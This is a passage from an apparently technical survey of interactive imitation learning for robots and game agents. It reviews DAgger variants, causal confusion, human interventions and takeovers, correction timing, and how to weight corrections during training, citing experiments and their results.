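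With plain cloning, extra laps by the expert did not reduce the number of falls per lap. The expert's laps were nearly all alike, so later laps contained no more recoveries than the first. DAgger's policy almost never fell after five rounds and didn't fall at all after 15. The policy from SMILe, an earlier method that randomly mixes the policies from all rounds, still fell about twice per lap after 20 rounds.

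The expert in the other game, Super Mario Bros., was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the result of any move. Each method received 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds. Cloning again stopped improving, because Mario kept getting stuck against obstacles. The planner always jumped from some distance away, so its demonstrations never included a state right beside an obstacle. DAgger's early policies got stuck too, but the planner then labelled those states.

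With DAgger, Mario travelled an average of 2,980 units on stages about 4,250 units long. The average rose slightly to 3,030 when the planner took control on randomly chosen steps, with the share of those steps halving each round. Ross and colleagues suggest that the planner freed Mario in the early rounds, so the data contained fewer examples of him stuck in the same place.

DAgger also read handwriting more accurately than cloning, getting 85.5% of letters right compared with 83.6%. In this task, the program reads a word from left to right and uses its guess for each letter to help with the next. The gain is probably smaller than in the kart game because a wrong guess affects only 26 of the 154 inputs for the next letter, whereas a wrong turn of the kart changes the whole image.

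### One label per run

Li and Zhang tested STAGGER, their version of DAgger that collects one expert label per run, on four simulated walking robots from the standard MuJoCo control tasks. Each run lasted up to 1,000 steps. The expert was a small network that had learned to walk by reinforcement learning, and the learner had the same architecture, so it could copy the expert very closely.

Li and Zhang repeated each experiment with ten random seeds. STAGGER matched or beat cloning on several tasks with half as many labels. The gains were clearest on the two harder robots, HalfCheetah and Walker2D, and smaller on Ant and Hopper. For Walker2D, Li and Zhang suggest that STAGGER would still be worthwhile if a requested label cost three times as much as an ordinary one.

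Part of this advantage may come from more varied training states. Li and Zhang gave cloning the expert's states in order along each demonstration. In a related test, the budget for Ant and Hopper was 400 labels, less than half of one demonstration, so cloning learned from 400 consecutive states in a single demonstration, while STAGGER's 400 labels came from 400 separate runs.

When Li and Zhang had the expert label every state of each run instead, the results were worse than STAGGER's and often worse than cloning's. An untrained Ant or HalfCheetah can move erratically for a whole episode, which uses up 1,000 labels on states that a better policy will never visit. The difference was smaller for Hopper and Walker2D, whose episodes end when the robot falls.

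WARM-STAGGER, which starts from existing demonstrations, performed about as well as STAGGER when all labels cost the same, and better on Ant. When a requested label cost twice as much as an ordinary one, WARM-STAGGER outperformed both behavior cloning and STAGGER across the four tasks, provided the initial set of demonstrations was a suitable size.

### When the learner can copy the expert

Corrections seem to help less when the learner can represent the expert's policy well. Laskey, Chuck and colleagues (2016), in *Comparing Human-Centric and Robot-Centric Sampling for Robot Deep Learning from Demonstrations*, compared expert-led collection, in which the expert performs the task, with robot-led collection, as in DAgger.

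The experiments used 100 randomly generated grid worlds of 15 by 15 cells, each with a goal and some penalty cells. A program computed the best action for every cell. When the learner was a linear SVM, which was too simple to copy this expert, robot-led collection did better, although neither method reached the expert's score. When the learner was a decision tree up to 100 levels deep, both methods reached the expert's score at the same rate.

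This agrees with Foster and colleagues' theorem that cloning needs no more trajectories than DAgger if the policy class contains the expert's policy. It doesn't contradict Li and Zhang's result, because Laskey and colleagues had the expert label whole runs.

Robot-led collection isn't always better for a simple learner, however. In another of Laskey and colleagues' tests, a robot had to reach a target in a plane where one distant region made it four times as heavy. The expert never entered that region, but the learner's early policies did. The expert's labels there required a different response to position and speed than the labels elsewhere, and a linear policy couldn't fit both. Over 200 trials, only the policy from expert-led collection converged to the expert's performance.

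They also proved that robot-led collection can fail permanently. Suppose a robot makes three choices between left and right, but its policy can only be "always left" or "always right". The expert starts by going left and normally continues left. One time in four, the robot slips to the right side, where it should go right for both remaining choices. "Always left" is the better policy on average.

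If the only initial demonstration includes a slip, its labels are left, right, right, and the learner picks "always right" by majority. The learner's own runs then always go to the right side and produce the same three labels, so its choice never changes. The probability of this is 1 in 4 after one initial demonstration and 1 in 256 after four. With enough expert-led demonstrations, the learner is certain to end up with "always left".

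Labels from the learner's own runs help when they show it how to return to the task, but they can do harm when they teach it to cope with situations it should never have entered, especially if it can't represent both kinds of behaviour.

### A car that brakes only when it is already braking

Additional ordinary demonstrations also help little when a policy has learned the wrong cue. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a car whose camera image includes a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. The light is an effect of braking, but a network can achieve a low training loss by using it as the cue to brake.

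Suppose the driver brakes for two seconds once a minute and the camera records ten frames a second. The brake light in each frame shows whether the driver was braking a tenth of a second earlier, so the rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in two frames out of 600, one when braking starts and one when it stops. But a car that follows this rule never brakes, because only its own braking can turn the light on.

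Another ten hours of driving would still contain two exceptions per minute, so the rule would look just as accurate. Corrections during the car's own runs are more useful because, when the car approaches a pedestrian without slowing down, it produces dozens of frames where the light is off and the expert's answer is "brake".

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect in five simulated tasks by adding the expert's previous action to the learner's inputs. In three of them, the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown, the previous action appeared as a small number on the screen. Networks with and without this extra input predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly, but those with it needed many more demonstrations to perform as well as those without it, or never did. In Pong, the network with the extra input had a lower loss on held-out demonstrations but scored fewer points.

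The same pattern appeared in earlier results by Wang and colleagues, who trained driving policies in the game GTA V. A policy that also received the car's past positions predicted the expert better, but it had about 6.5 collisions in the driving test, compared with 3.4 for the policy without them.

### Finding the right cue

De Haan and colleagues' remedy starts by training one network to act with any subset of its inputs. During training, they switch inputs off at random and tell the network which ones are on:

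$$\pi_G(x) = f(x \odot G,\ G)$$

Here x is the list of n inputs, G is a list of n ones and zeros, and x ⊙ G sets an input to zero wherever G has a zero. The network then contains 2ⁿ policies. The MountainCar task, where a weak car has to rock its way up a hill, has three inputs when the previous action is included along with position and speed, giving eight policies.

The demonstrations alone were not enough to determine which of the eight was right. De Haan and colleagues tried a standard statistical test for causes, which checks whether an input helps predict the action once the previous state and action are known. But the previous state and action already determine the car's current position and speed, so the test found that none of the three inputs mattered.

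They therefore tested the policies in one of two ways:

- *Trial runs.* The learner runs policies with different inputs switched on and records the total reward of each episode. A linear regression estimates how much each input contributes, and later runs favour the inputs that seem to help.
- *Targeted queries.* The learner finds the states where its policies disagree most and asks the expert about only those. A policy that watches the brake light and one that watches the road agree almost everywhere, but a label for a frame with a pedestrian ahead and the light off separates them.

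In MountainCar and Hopper, both methods identified the right inputs. After tens of episodes, trial runs brought performance close to that of a policy without the misleading input. Targeted queries closed only part of the gap, but used far fewer labels than DAgger. De Haan and colleagues report results for MountainCar after 20 queries, whereas DAgger needed hundreds to reach similar rewards. In Hopper, DAgger needed tens of thousands.

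In the Atari games, trial runs again helped, but targeted queries did not. De Haan and colleagues think this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect measure of how well a policy plays. Trial runs avoid the problem by measuring reward directly, but they require a reward signal and a place where bad policies can run safely.

Both methods also need inputs that separate the cause from the false cue. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that each contained some of the others, the reward after targeted queries fell from −140 to −165. For the games, they had to compress each image into 30 or 50 numbers, hoping that each number would represent a separate feature.

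Searching over all subsets is impossible with larger image representations. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) uses an encoder that turns each image into 153,600 numbers. Its method, Causal-ACT, learns which of these numbers to use while it trains the policy. It outperformed both the same kind of policy without this step and a policy trained on randomly varied scenes.

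Other methods use extra information about what matters in the image. *GABRIL* (2025) steers the policy's attention using records of where people looked. It also improved an earlier method, OREO, which randomly hides whole objects from the policy during training.

Finding the false cue remains difficult. *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025) notes that a network may rely on a background texture rather than an object's shape because the texture is easier to learn. In the bookshelf task of Agia and colleagues, where the false cue was a white background, a rival method for scoring demonstrations seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book. If the real cause is missing from the inputs, like the pedestrians hidden from the car's camera in the earlier example, selecting among the inputs cannot recover it. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision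 Policies with Guarantees* (2026) points out that de Haan and colleagues and several later studies assume the confounding factor can be observed.

### A scripted teacher with bad habits

A programmed expert can create false cues of its own. In *Learning from an Imitable Teacher*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe how they found several in their entry for the MetaFine challenge, a competition with five simulated tasks for a robot arm. Competing as Team Friday, they came second of 16.

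Team Friday's teacher was a script that read exact object positions from the simulator. The student policy received camera images, the robot's joint positions and a code for the instruction. It had no memory and carried out eight actions between observations. The teacher almost always succeeded, but a student trained on its plain demonstrations inserted a letter-shaped peg into its slot in only 13 of 80 episodes. Team Friday traced the failures to the content of the demonstrations.

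One cause of the stalls was that the teacher sometimes held the arm still for 13 to 25 steps to let it settle. The student learned to hold still when given images from these pauses, and holding still produced the same image again. The teacher's script eventually moves on, but a student without memory has no record of how long it has waited. One network failed all 240 of its test episodes, usually because it held a correctly inserted peg until time ran out. Team Friday limited the pauses to three steps and made the teacher release the peg as soon as it was in place, which removed the stalls.

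In the switch-pressing task, the teacher always started its push 4 cm above the point of contact. Every demonstration therefore fit both "push down 4 cm" and "push down to the switch", and the student learned to push down 4 cm. If it started 10 mm too high or too low, the push ended about 11 mm off and missed. The teacher now starts from a random height between 2.5 and 7 cm, so only the position of the switch predicts where to stop. With this change and shorter pauses, successes rose from 439 to 497 out of 500, although the new dataset was also twice as large.

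The corrections also caused a fault. When the teacher took over from a struggling student, it first raised the arm 2 cm, whereas in ordinary demonstrations it went straight down to the peg. Each behaviour worked by itself, but a student trained on both got stuck between them, hovering 1.5 to 2 cm above the peg, in 48 of its 83 failures. Team Friday changed the takeovers so that the teacher continued from the current height, then collected another round of them. Failures to grasp the peg then fell from 88 to 11 in 480 episodes.

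The table shows results on the letter task across these changes. "Local" results are from Team Friday's own tests, and "official" results are competition scores, which also cover changes in lighting and camera position.

| Main change to the training data | Episodes | Local successes | Official score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain demonstrations | 1,541 | 13 of 80 | – |
| Varied grasps, staged errors, takeovers | 4,067 | 34 of 80 | 0.442 |
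| Short pauses, prompt release, more takeovers | 3,818 | 61 of 80 | – |
| Takeovers continue from current height | 5,358 | 71 of 80 | 0.817 |
| Release only once the peg is seated, two more takeover rounds | 9,674 | – | 0.875 |

The increase from 34 to 61 successes is the best evidence that the teacher's behaviour mattered, because the network was the same and the dataset was slightly smaller. But Team Friday made several changes at once, so the table can't show how much each contributed. The first network also differed slightly from the later ones.

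Team Friday's overall score was 0.947, with task scores from 0.88 for the letters to 1.00 for the switches. The organisers' baseline, a version of π₀ fine-tuned for each task, scored 0.430. The gap is weaker evidence about the quality of the demonstrations because the baseline had only 200 to 400 per task, while Team Friday had between 896 and 9,674.

### Rules for when to ask

Team Friday wrote the takeover conditions by hand, such as when the student stalled or closed its gripper on nothing. Other methods calculate when the expert should step in. EnsembleDAgger trains several copies of the policy and treats disagreement among them as a sign of an unfamiliar state. LazyDAgger applies a stricter standard for giving control back to the robot than for letting it keep control, which reduces the number of handovers. ThriftyDAgger also estimates the risk of failure and adjusts its thresholds to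 a budget for human help. De Haan and colleagues achieved their savings from targeted queries with a similar rule, using disagreement to select the states.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *How to Guide Your Learner*, argue that these rules rest on intuition, and derive one from the cost of mistakes. In their method, AdapMen, the expert takes over only if the learner's action would lose more than p of future reward compared with the expert's. If this happens in a fraction δ of states, and the learner's error rate on the data from those states is ε, its regret over an episode of H steps is at most

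$$pH + \delta\,\varepsilon H^2$$

Raising p makes the expert ignore more small mistakes, which increases the first term, but step in less often, which reduces the second. With p = 0 and δ = 1, the expert is always in control and the bound is εH², as for cloning. For H = 100 and ε = 0.01, that is 100 points. If raising p to 0.02 lowers δ to 0.05, the bound falls to 2 + 5 = 7 points.

Liu and colleagues report near-expert performance in a driving simulator and Atari games, with much less expert involvement than earlier methods. But their rule for deciding when the expert should take over uses the expert's action at every step. A program can supply those actions automatically, whereas a person would have to keep deciding what to do even while the learner was in control. Counting only takeovers would therefore overstate how much effort the method saves a person.

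### What a programmed expert leaves out

In *LLM-based Interactive Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Werner, Chu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to program the teacher instead of having a person do it. From a short description of a task, the model wrote code that chose an action for each state. During training, this code approved the simulated robot's action if it pointed in a similar direction to the code's own choice, and replaced it otherwise. The resulting policies succeeded more often than those trained by behavior cloning and at least as often as those from a method with a human teacher. This approach reduces the work of programming a teacher, but programmed teachers' corrections still differ from a person's in several ways.

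A programmed expert responds instantly. If a person reacts half a second late in a game with five decisions a second, the correction arrives two or three states after the one it was meant for. A program can also label states for hours without fatigue. The planner in the Mario experiment supplied up to 100,000 labels per method, which would take a person about 28 hours at one label per second.

Human inconsistency is harder to simulate. When Laskey and colleagues gave the grid-world learners random labels 30% of the time, the learners still reached the expert's score with both ways of collecting data, though they needed more of it. Independent random errors average out as data accumulates, but errors from a person who misjudges the same kind of situation each time do not.

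Laskey and colleagues also ran a pilot study in which ten students taught a real robot arm to push one object away from a cluster. Each student gave 20 demonstrations with a game controller, then gave 40 more and, separately, labelled 40 of the robot's own runs from video. Policies trained with the extra demonstrations succeeded about 60% of the time, compared with 40% for those trained with the labelled runs.

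To find out why, the researchers asked five of the students to label recordings of their own demonstrations, using the same video interface. The labels' correlation with the students' original actions was 0.60 for rotating the arm and only 0.22 for extending it. A deterministic program's labels would match its original actions perfectly.

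## Experiments with people correcting robots

The students in Laskey and colleagues' pilot study labelled video, but labelling for DAgger while the robot moves is also hard. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) explain in *Expert Intervention Learning* that people who label a car's driving in real time, without controlling the car, tend to respond late and then overcorrect.

If the learner chooses when to ask for help, the person gives fewer labels but can't predict when the requests will come. People are sensitive to delay and timing when they share control of a moving vehicle. They find it harder to give an isolated action on demand than to drive without interruption, and frequent switches of control can make the car unstable.

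People who correct physical robots usually watch the robot run its policy, take over when they see a reason to, and hand back control afterwards. HG-DAgger, which Kelly and colleagues introduced in 2019, built DAgger around this kind of *intervention*. HG stands for "human-gated", meaning that a person decides who is in control. The algorithm adds only the states in which the person was in control to the training data. According to Spencer and colleagues, this reduced the number of samples needed to reach baseline performance in driving tasks. HG-DAgger has since become a standard comparison for newer methods.

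### What a takeover implies

HG-DAgger ignores the steps the robot takes on its own. If a car drives itself well for 50 steps and a person then steers for 12, HG-DAgger learns from only those 12. Spencer and colleagues' method, Expert Intervention Learning (EIL), also uses the other 50.

EIL assumes that the expert regards some combinations of state and action as good enough. She lets the robot drive while it stays within them, even if she would have acted differently, and takes over to steer it back when it leaves them. The robot's driving was therefore acceptable whenever she didn't intervene, but its last few actions before she took over probably weren't.

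To turn this into a training rule, EIL gives each action a in state s a cost score Q(s, a), and the policy takes the action with the lowest score. A fixed number B separates acceptable scores from unacceptable ones. Each intervention then provides three kinds of constraint:

- Q(s, a) ≤ B for the robot's actions up to some point before the takeover.
- Q(s, a) > B for the robot's actions between that point and the takeover.
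- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for the expert's action a and every alternative a′ during the takeover.

If the designer treats the last 15 steps before a takeover as bad, the run in the example above provides 35 good steps, 15 bad ones and 12 demonstrated ones. If the expert never intervenes, all the steps count as good, whereas HG-DAgger would learn nothing from the run.

A policy may not be able to satisfy every constraint, so training minimises the total violation:

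$$\sum_{\text{good}} \max(0,\, Q - B) \;+\; \sum_{\text{bad}} \max(0,\, B - Q) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{\text{expert}} \sum_{a'} \max\big(0,\, Q(s,a) - Q(s,a')\big)$$

The weight λ sets how much the expert's own actions count. With B = 0, a bad action that has a score of −0.4 adds 0.4 to the total. Training raises its score, which makes the policy less likely to choose it again. (As printed, the total is also zero for a policy that scores every action at exactly B, so anyone who implements the formula should add a small margin.)

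Spencer and colleagues prove, with the same online-learning argument as for DAgger, that some policy in the sequence does nearly as well on this total as the best fixed policy in hindsight. The guarantee for HG-DAgger covers only the last term, so a policy could copy the expert's recoveries perfectly and still need constant rescuing. The first two terms can also be used alone, so a robot can learn from someone who only presses an emergency stop.

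The designer has to decide how many steps before a takeover to treat as bad. Spencer and colleagues used a one-tenth-scale car that planned 15 steps ahead, or about 3 metres. They marked the 15 steps before each takeover as bad because the car had usually been planning its mistake for about that long, which was much longer than the driver's reaction time.

The car chose among 64 short manoeuvres and scored each one on four measurements, such as curvature and distance to the nearest obstacle, plus a constant. Every method started with the same poor settings and one demonstration, then had 24 runs of up to 70 steps to learn a sharp right turn.

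| Method | Expert's steps until no more collisions | All steps until no more collisions | Jerkiness of steering after 24 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning | over 1,680 | over 1,680 | 0.0090 |
| HG-DAgger | 223 | 560 | 0.0217 |
| EIL | 311 | 1,120 | 0.0135 |
| Human driver | – | – | 0.0114 |

Cloning never learned to avoid collisions. HG-DAgger learned in half as many total steps as EIL, but its final policy weaved from side to side. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weaving to HG-DAgger's training data, which consisted mostly of abrupt recoveries. EIL also learned from the smooth driving that the expert had not interrupted. On the real car, this extra information made the driving smoother but did not speed up learning. In simulation, where a program with fixed standards decided when to intervene, EIL learned fastest.

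In simulation, Spencer and colleagues also varied how readily the expert intervened. An expert that took over too readily prevented the learner from reaching varied states, while one that was too tolerant gave it little to learn from. The learner performed best after 200 steps with an expert between these extremes. In a separate racing game, the programmed expert often gave very different scores to states that looked alike. EIL and HG-DAgger learned quickly at first but then stopped improving. Spencer and colleagues expect an inconsistent human novice to have a similar effect, though their own human driver had practised intervening consistently.

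### Taking over before the mistake

If a person waits for a visible mistake before correcting the robot, the correction starts in the middle of that mistake. For example, if the gripper has closed beside a carrot, the person first has to open it and lift the arm. The recording then contains a recovery as well as the grasp, and a policy trained on many such recordings may back away from carrots it was about to pick up correctly. Team Friday's simulated robot had a similar fault when takeovers began with raising the arm.

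Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, tested whether earlier takeovers avoid this. Every half-second, their robot arm planned its next 1.5 seconds of motion. In *proactive* collection, the operator wore a headset that showed the gripper's planned path in the space around the robot. If the path led towards the pot before the gripper had picked up the carrot, she could take over before the arm moved that way. The headset kept showing new plans while she was in control, and she handed back control when one looked acceptable. In *reactive* collection, she watched the arm without the headset and took over when an error happened or seemed likely.

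The four tasks were to pick up a banana, fold a towel, cook a carrot (put a pot on a stove, the carrot in the pot and the lid on top) and put a lemon in a drawer. The first policy for the banana task was trained on three demonstrations, and each of the others on ten. Jiang and colleagues recorded five reactive and five proactive correction episodes for each task, and each episode could include several takeovers. A *hybrid* set combined three of the reactive episodes with two of the proactive ones. The table shows success rates over 25 trials after cloning on the old demonstrations and the corrections together.

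| Corrections | Banana | Towel | Carrot | Lemon | Total successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 24% | 4% | 0% | 16 of 100 |
| Reactive | 56% | 48% | 24% | 20% | 37 of 100 |
| Proactive | 56% | 40% | 28% | 36% | 40 of 100 |
| Hybrid | 60% | 52% | 36% | 60% | 52 of 100 |

Five episodes of either kind more than doubled the number of successes, but earlier takeovers were hardly better than later ones. The hybrid set did best on every task, plausibly because a robot needs to learn both how to avoid errors and how to recover from them. But much of the hybrid set's lead comes from the lemon task, and each result comes from a single set of five recordings, so another set might change the ranking.

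The timing of corrections had a clearer effect on how the robot moved. In a separate test of the cloned policies, Jiang and colleagues counted recovery movements that the robot made when nothing had gone wrong. Policies trained with reactive corrections produced 214 of these movements in 120 successful episodes, compared with 21 in 120 for policies trained with proactive corrections. Corrections made up a similar share of the training data in both cases, so their content probably caused the difference.

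The best timing also depends on how the policy is trained on the recordings. Jiang and colleagues' method teaches the policy to prefer the operator's actions to the ones it had planned. With that method, the totals were 31 successes for reactive corrections, 54 for proactive ones and 12 for the hybrid set, which had been the best for cloning. Their headline result, a rise in average success from 44.0% to 70.3%, compares reactive corrections under cloning with proactive ones under the new method, so it doesn't measure the effect of timing alone.

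### Rewinding and blending

An operator can also let the mistake happen and then move the robot back to a point before it. Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards High-DoF Dexterous Manipulation through VLA Post-Training*, did this with a two-armed robot whose two hands have 20 joints each. The system stores the last five seconds of the robot's positions. When the operator decides the robot is about to fail, she picks a moment within those five seconds, and the robot returns to the position it had then. Her correction can therefore start from a point before the error built up.

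Taking over a robotic hand creates a further problem because the operator controls it with a glove, and her fingers are rarely in the same position as the robot's when she takes over. If the robot copied her at once, its fingers would jump and might drop the object. The recording would also begin with the two hands aligning, which has nothing to do with the task.

Jiang and colleagues avoid such a jump by applying only the changes in the operator's hand position to the robot arm. Zhu, Yao and colleagues wanted finger commands to mean the same thing in demonstrations, corrections and the policy's output, so they kept absolute positions. Their interface shows the operator's hand beside the robot's so that she can match its pose before she takes over. It then blends the two commands over two seconds. At s seconds after the takeover, the robot receives

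$$q = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{hold}} + \alpha\,q_{\text{operator}}, \qquad \alpha = \min(s/2,\ 1)$$

where q_hold is the last command before the takeover and q_operator is the operator's current finger position. For example, suppose a robot finger is bent at 60 degrees and the operator's at 20. If she holds still, the robot's finger receives a command of 50 degrees after half a second, 40 after one second and 20 after two. Without blending, the robot's speed limit of 10 degrees per frame would let the finger cover the whole distance in four frames, or about 0.13 seconds.

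As in noise injection, the recording contains the operator's own commands during the blend, not the mixture that the robot received.

Zhu, Yao and colleagues first trained policies on 200 demonstrations for each of five tasks with a marker pen. They then collected two rounds of 50 corrections for four of the tasks and tested each policy in 20 trials:

- Picking up the marker, removing its cap and writing a word all reached 100% success after the corrections.
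- Passing the marker from one hand to the other rose from 10% to 65% after the first 50 corrections, but only to 70% after the next 50.
- Rotating the marker within one hand stayed at 50% because the method couldn't be used. Rewinding moves the robot's fingers back but doesn't put the marker back where it was between them.

The last two tasks reached 100% only after a further stage of reinforcement learning. Rewinding also helps little when the mistake has an effect the robot can't undo, such as a spilled drink.

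With the same total number of episodes, policies trained with corrections did better than those trained only on demonstrations in all four tasks. But a correction episode took about twice as much of the operator's time as a demonstration. Zhu, Yao and colleagues estimate 3.9 hours of work for 100 correction episodes and 2.0 hours for 100 demonstrations, including resets and time spent watching the robot. The time spent on a task's 100 corrections would therefore have been enough for about 195 more demonstrations. The ratio of these times is a rough practical counterpart to the cost ratio C in Li and Zhang's theory, though it compares whole episodes instead of single labels.

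The comparison also tests the whole procedure at once, so it doesn't show how much the rewinding or the blending contributed. Eight of the nine authors work for the company that makes the hands.

### Steering in place of full control

Gloves, headsets and motion controllers limit who can correct a robot and where. *RoboPrompt* (Zou, Shi and colleagues, 2026) lets users give brief hints while the policy continues to control the robot. They can mark a point on the camera image, draw a path, or name a rough direction.

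A hint like this doesn't specify how the arm should turn or how fast it should move, so a small model converts it into a complete draft of the next few movements. Zou and colleagues trained this model on 500 recordings of the robot moving around without a set task. They created the training hints automatically by overlaying the gripper's path on the camera image from before the movement.

The robot's main policy then adjusts the draft to suit the task. The policies in these experiments normally start from random noise ε, as diffusion policies do. RoboPrompt starts them from a mixture of the draft and noise:

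$$z = (1-\gamma)\,a_{\text{draft}} + \gamma\,\varepsilon$$

At γ = 0 the robot follows the draft exactly, and at γ = 1 the policy acts as if there had been no hint. RoboPrompt raises γ each time the robot replans, so the hint's influence fades. In practice, even a little noise let the policy change the draft abruptly. Zou and colleagues made the transition smoother by replacing part of the random noise with noise obtained by running the policy's process backwards from the draft.

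The first experiment tested whether hints could change what a robot was doing. It used three policies trained to move bread from a bowl to a pot or to either slot of a toaster, with the same written instruction for all three destinations. A user steered the robot to one of the destinations. For the policy π₀.₅, average progress on the task rose from 59.6% without steering to between 72.4% and 89.8%, depending on the destination. The other two policies started at about 46% and reached between 52% and 71%. Users steered 2.4 to 4.8 times per trial on average, and the robot moved in the indicated direction at least 97% of the time.

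Zou and colleagues then used the steered runs as corrective demonstrations. They started with 100 ordinary demonstrations per task and ran two or three rounds of collection and retraining. They report that success rose with each round. The table shows the average changes from the original policy to the last round.

| Test | Increase in success rate | Steering inputs before | Steering inputs after |
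|---|---|---|---|
| π₀.₅ on three tasks (bread, hanging a cup, pushing a ball) | 15.5% | 2.86 | 1.60 |
| Three policies on the bread task | 21.3% | 2.60 | 0.47 |

If the same person steers in every round, the fall in steering inputs may be due partly to her growing practice and not only to better policies. In another test, six people who had never used the system received a five-minute introduction and did five trials each. They made about as much progress on the bread task as experienced users with the same policy, but intervened more often. Zou and colleagues think experienced users had learned to anticipate the robot's failures.

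A steered run is also a less direct demonstration than a takeover, because most of its details come from the draft model and the policy. Even successful runs contained hesitations and detours. Zou and colleagues retrained the policy on 20 successful runs that resembled expert demonstrations and didn't take too long. It moved more smoothly and made more progress on all three tasks than when they retrained it on 20 successful runs chosen at random.

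### Training people to teach

Few people supplied the corrections in these experiments, and each research group was testing its own method. Spencer and colleagues used one trained driver, and Jiang and colleagues don't report how many operators they had. The tasks were also short. The marker tasks took no more than about 30 seconds, and each run of the small car covered 10 to 15 metres. The six newcomers who tried RoboPrompt were the most similar to the ordinary owners who might have to correct a robot at home.

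Zhu, Sun and Howard (2024), in *Using Machine Teaching to Boost Novices' Robot Teaching Skill*, studied whether novices can learn to give better demonstrations. They ran one experiment with a simulated robot arm and one with a real arm, each with 32 participants who had no background in robotics. A screen showed the arm in a few positions, and the participant drew an arrow for the action it should take in each. Ridge regression then fitted a linear policy to these arrows.

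Participants first taught the arm to reach a point and then to reach a line, without help. Next they taught the first skill eight more times. After each arrow, one of the two groups, the guided group, also saw the ideal arrow, which the researchers could calculate because they knew the target policy. Finally, everyone taught both skills again without guidance. The researchers measured teaching error as the distance between the parameters the robot had learned and those of the target policy.

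| Guided group's reduction in teaching error | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| First skill, last round with guidance | 69% | 88% |
| First skill, after guidance ended | 51% | about 76% |
| Second skill, never guided | 50% | 77% |

The 76% is calculated from the average errors. The unguided groups didn't improve consistently, although they could also see what the robot had learned. Zhu, Sun and Howard's headline figure of a 79% improvement is the average of the first row, so it covers people who were still receiving guidance. Their gains without guidance were smaller but still large.

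Novices in both groups often pointed their first arrows at the target but made them too long. Those without guidance then mostly changed the direction and left the length alone. On the real arm, the target policy moved the gripper a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so the ideal arrow at 10 centimetres from the target was 2 centimetres long. Someone who drew an 8-centimetre arrow every time would teach the arm to reach the target sooner, but the researchers' measure would count this as a large error.

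The policy for reaching a line also covered a fifth of the remaining distance at each step, so a participant who had learned to draw arrows of that length for the first skill could use the same rule for the second. The experiment therefore shows transfer between two closely related skills. It may be only weak evidence that learning to teach reaching would make someone better at teaching a robot to fold towels.

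The same group extended the approach to rewards in *Training People to Reward Robots* (Sun, Zhu and Howard, 2025). Twenty novices scored a robot arm's movements with a slider, using eight scores to teach each skill. Half of them saw the ideal score beside their own during training, which began with simple comparisons and ended with random movements. The study reports that guidance improved the robot's learning by 89% on reaching a point, the skill used in training, and by 70% on reaching a line.

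Here too, participants partly had to learn the researchers' conventions. The ideal score depended on the arm's distance from the target and the size of its movement, but not on the movement's direction. A long movement that took the arm straight to the target therefore received the lowest possible score, which few people would guess. The rule for the line was the same, except that it used distance to the line instead of distance to the point.

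Neither study let participants choose which situations to demonstrate or score. Zhu, Sun and Howard selected the arm's positions themselves, partly because earlier research had found that people struggle to pick states that test whether a robot generalises. Someone correcting a deployed robot has to choose the situation as well as demonstrate the action. In the diamond game, the choice of board determined how many faults a correct demonstration repaired.

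## Robot experiments on how to train on the corrections

After an operator records corrections, an engineer has to decide how to train on them. She can retrain the policy from scratch on the old and new data, or continue training from its current weights (*fine-tuning*). She can also leave the policy as it is and train a small second network that adjusts its actions.

The way a policy is trained on corrections can decide whether they help at all. In *Compliant Residual DAgger*, Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tried several methods of training a robot arm on corrections to a book-shelving task, in which it had to stand books up on a shelf. The original policy succeeded in 40% of trials. One method cut that to about 10%, and another raised it to 100%.

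### How much of the training each kind of record gets

Methods that change the policy itself mostly keep the ordinary cloning loss and differ in how often training uses each kind of record:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_c p_c\ \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D_c}\left[\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here D_c contains the records of kind c, such as demonstrations or interventions, and p_c is that kind's share of the training. The shares add up to 1. (Policies that generate actions from random noise use a different measure of mismatch, but the shares work the same way.)

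If the engineer draws records at random from the whole dataset, each kind of record is drawn in proportion to how many there are. Suppose she has 150 demonstrations and 50 corrected runs, all the same length, and the operator was in control for a fifth of each corrected run. The corrections then make up only 5% of the training data, so the policy may hardly change. If she fine-tunes on the corrections alone, the loss no longer depends on whether the policy can still do what it did well before.

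### Weighting by who was in control

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2023) presents Sirius, a system that sets these shares according to who controlled the robot and when. Sirius sorts all records into four kinds: demonstrations, interventions, the robot's last 15 actions before each takeover, and the robot's other actions. Fifteen actions take about two seconds, the operator's average reaction time.

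Sirius always gives interventions half of the training weight and gives the 15 actions before a takeover none. Demonstrations keep the share they have in the data, and the robot's other actions get the rest. To do this, Sirius multiplies the loss on each record by its kind's target share divided by that kind's fraction of the data. The table shows the result for an invented dataset.

| Kind of record | Fraction of the data | Share of the training | Weight per record |
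|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Interventions | 10% | 50% | 5 |
| Robot's actions just before a takeover | 5% | 0% | 0 |
| Robot's other actions | 65% | 30% | 0.46 |

Sirius gives zero weight to the robot's actions just before a person takes over. Otherwise, training would push the policy to repeat its mistake in one state and correct it in a nearly identical one, and there may be no policy that fits such contradictory data. Spencer and colleagues' EIL instead trains the policy to avoid those actions. Unlike HG-DAgger, Sirius keeps the robot's other actions, because earlier studies had found that policies trained without them did worse.

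Liu and colleagues ran three rounds of deployment and training. In each round, the robot worked under supervision until the operator's interventions totaled a third as many steps as the original demonstrations. Sirius then trained a new policy on all the data collected so far. The operator stepped in whenever necessary, so every task succeeded even while the policy was still poor.

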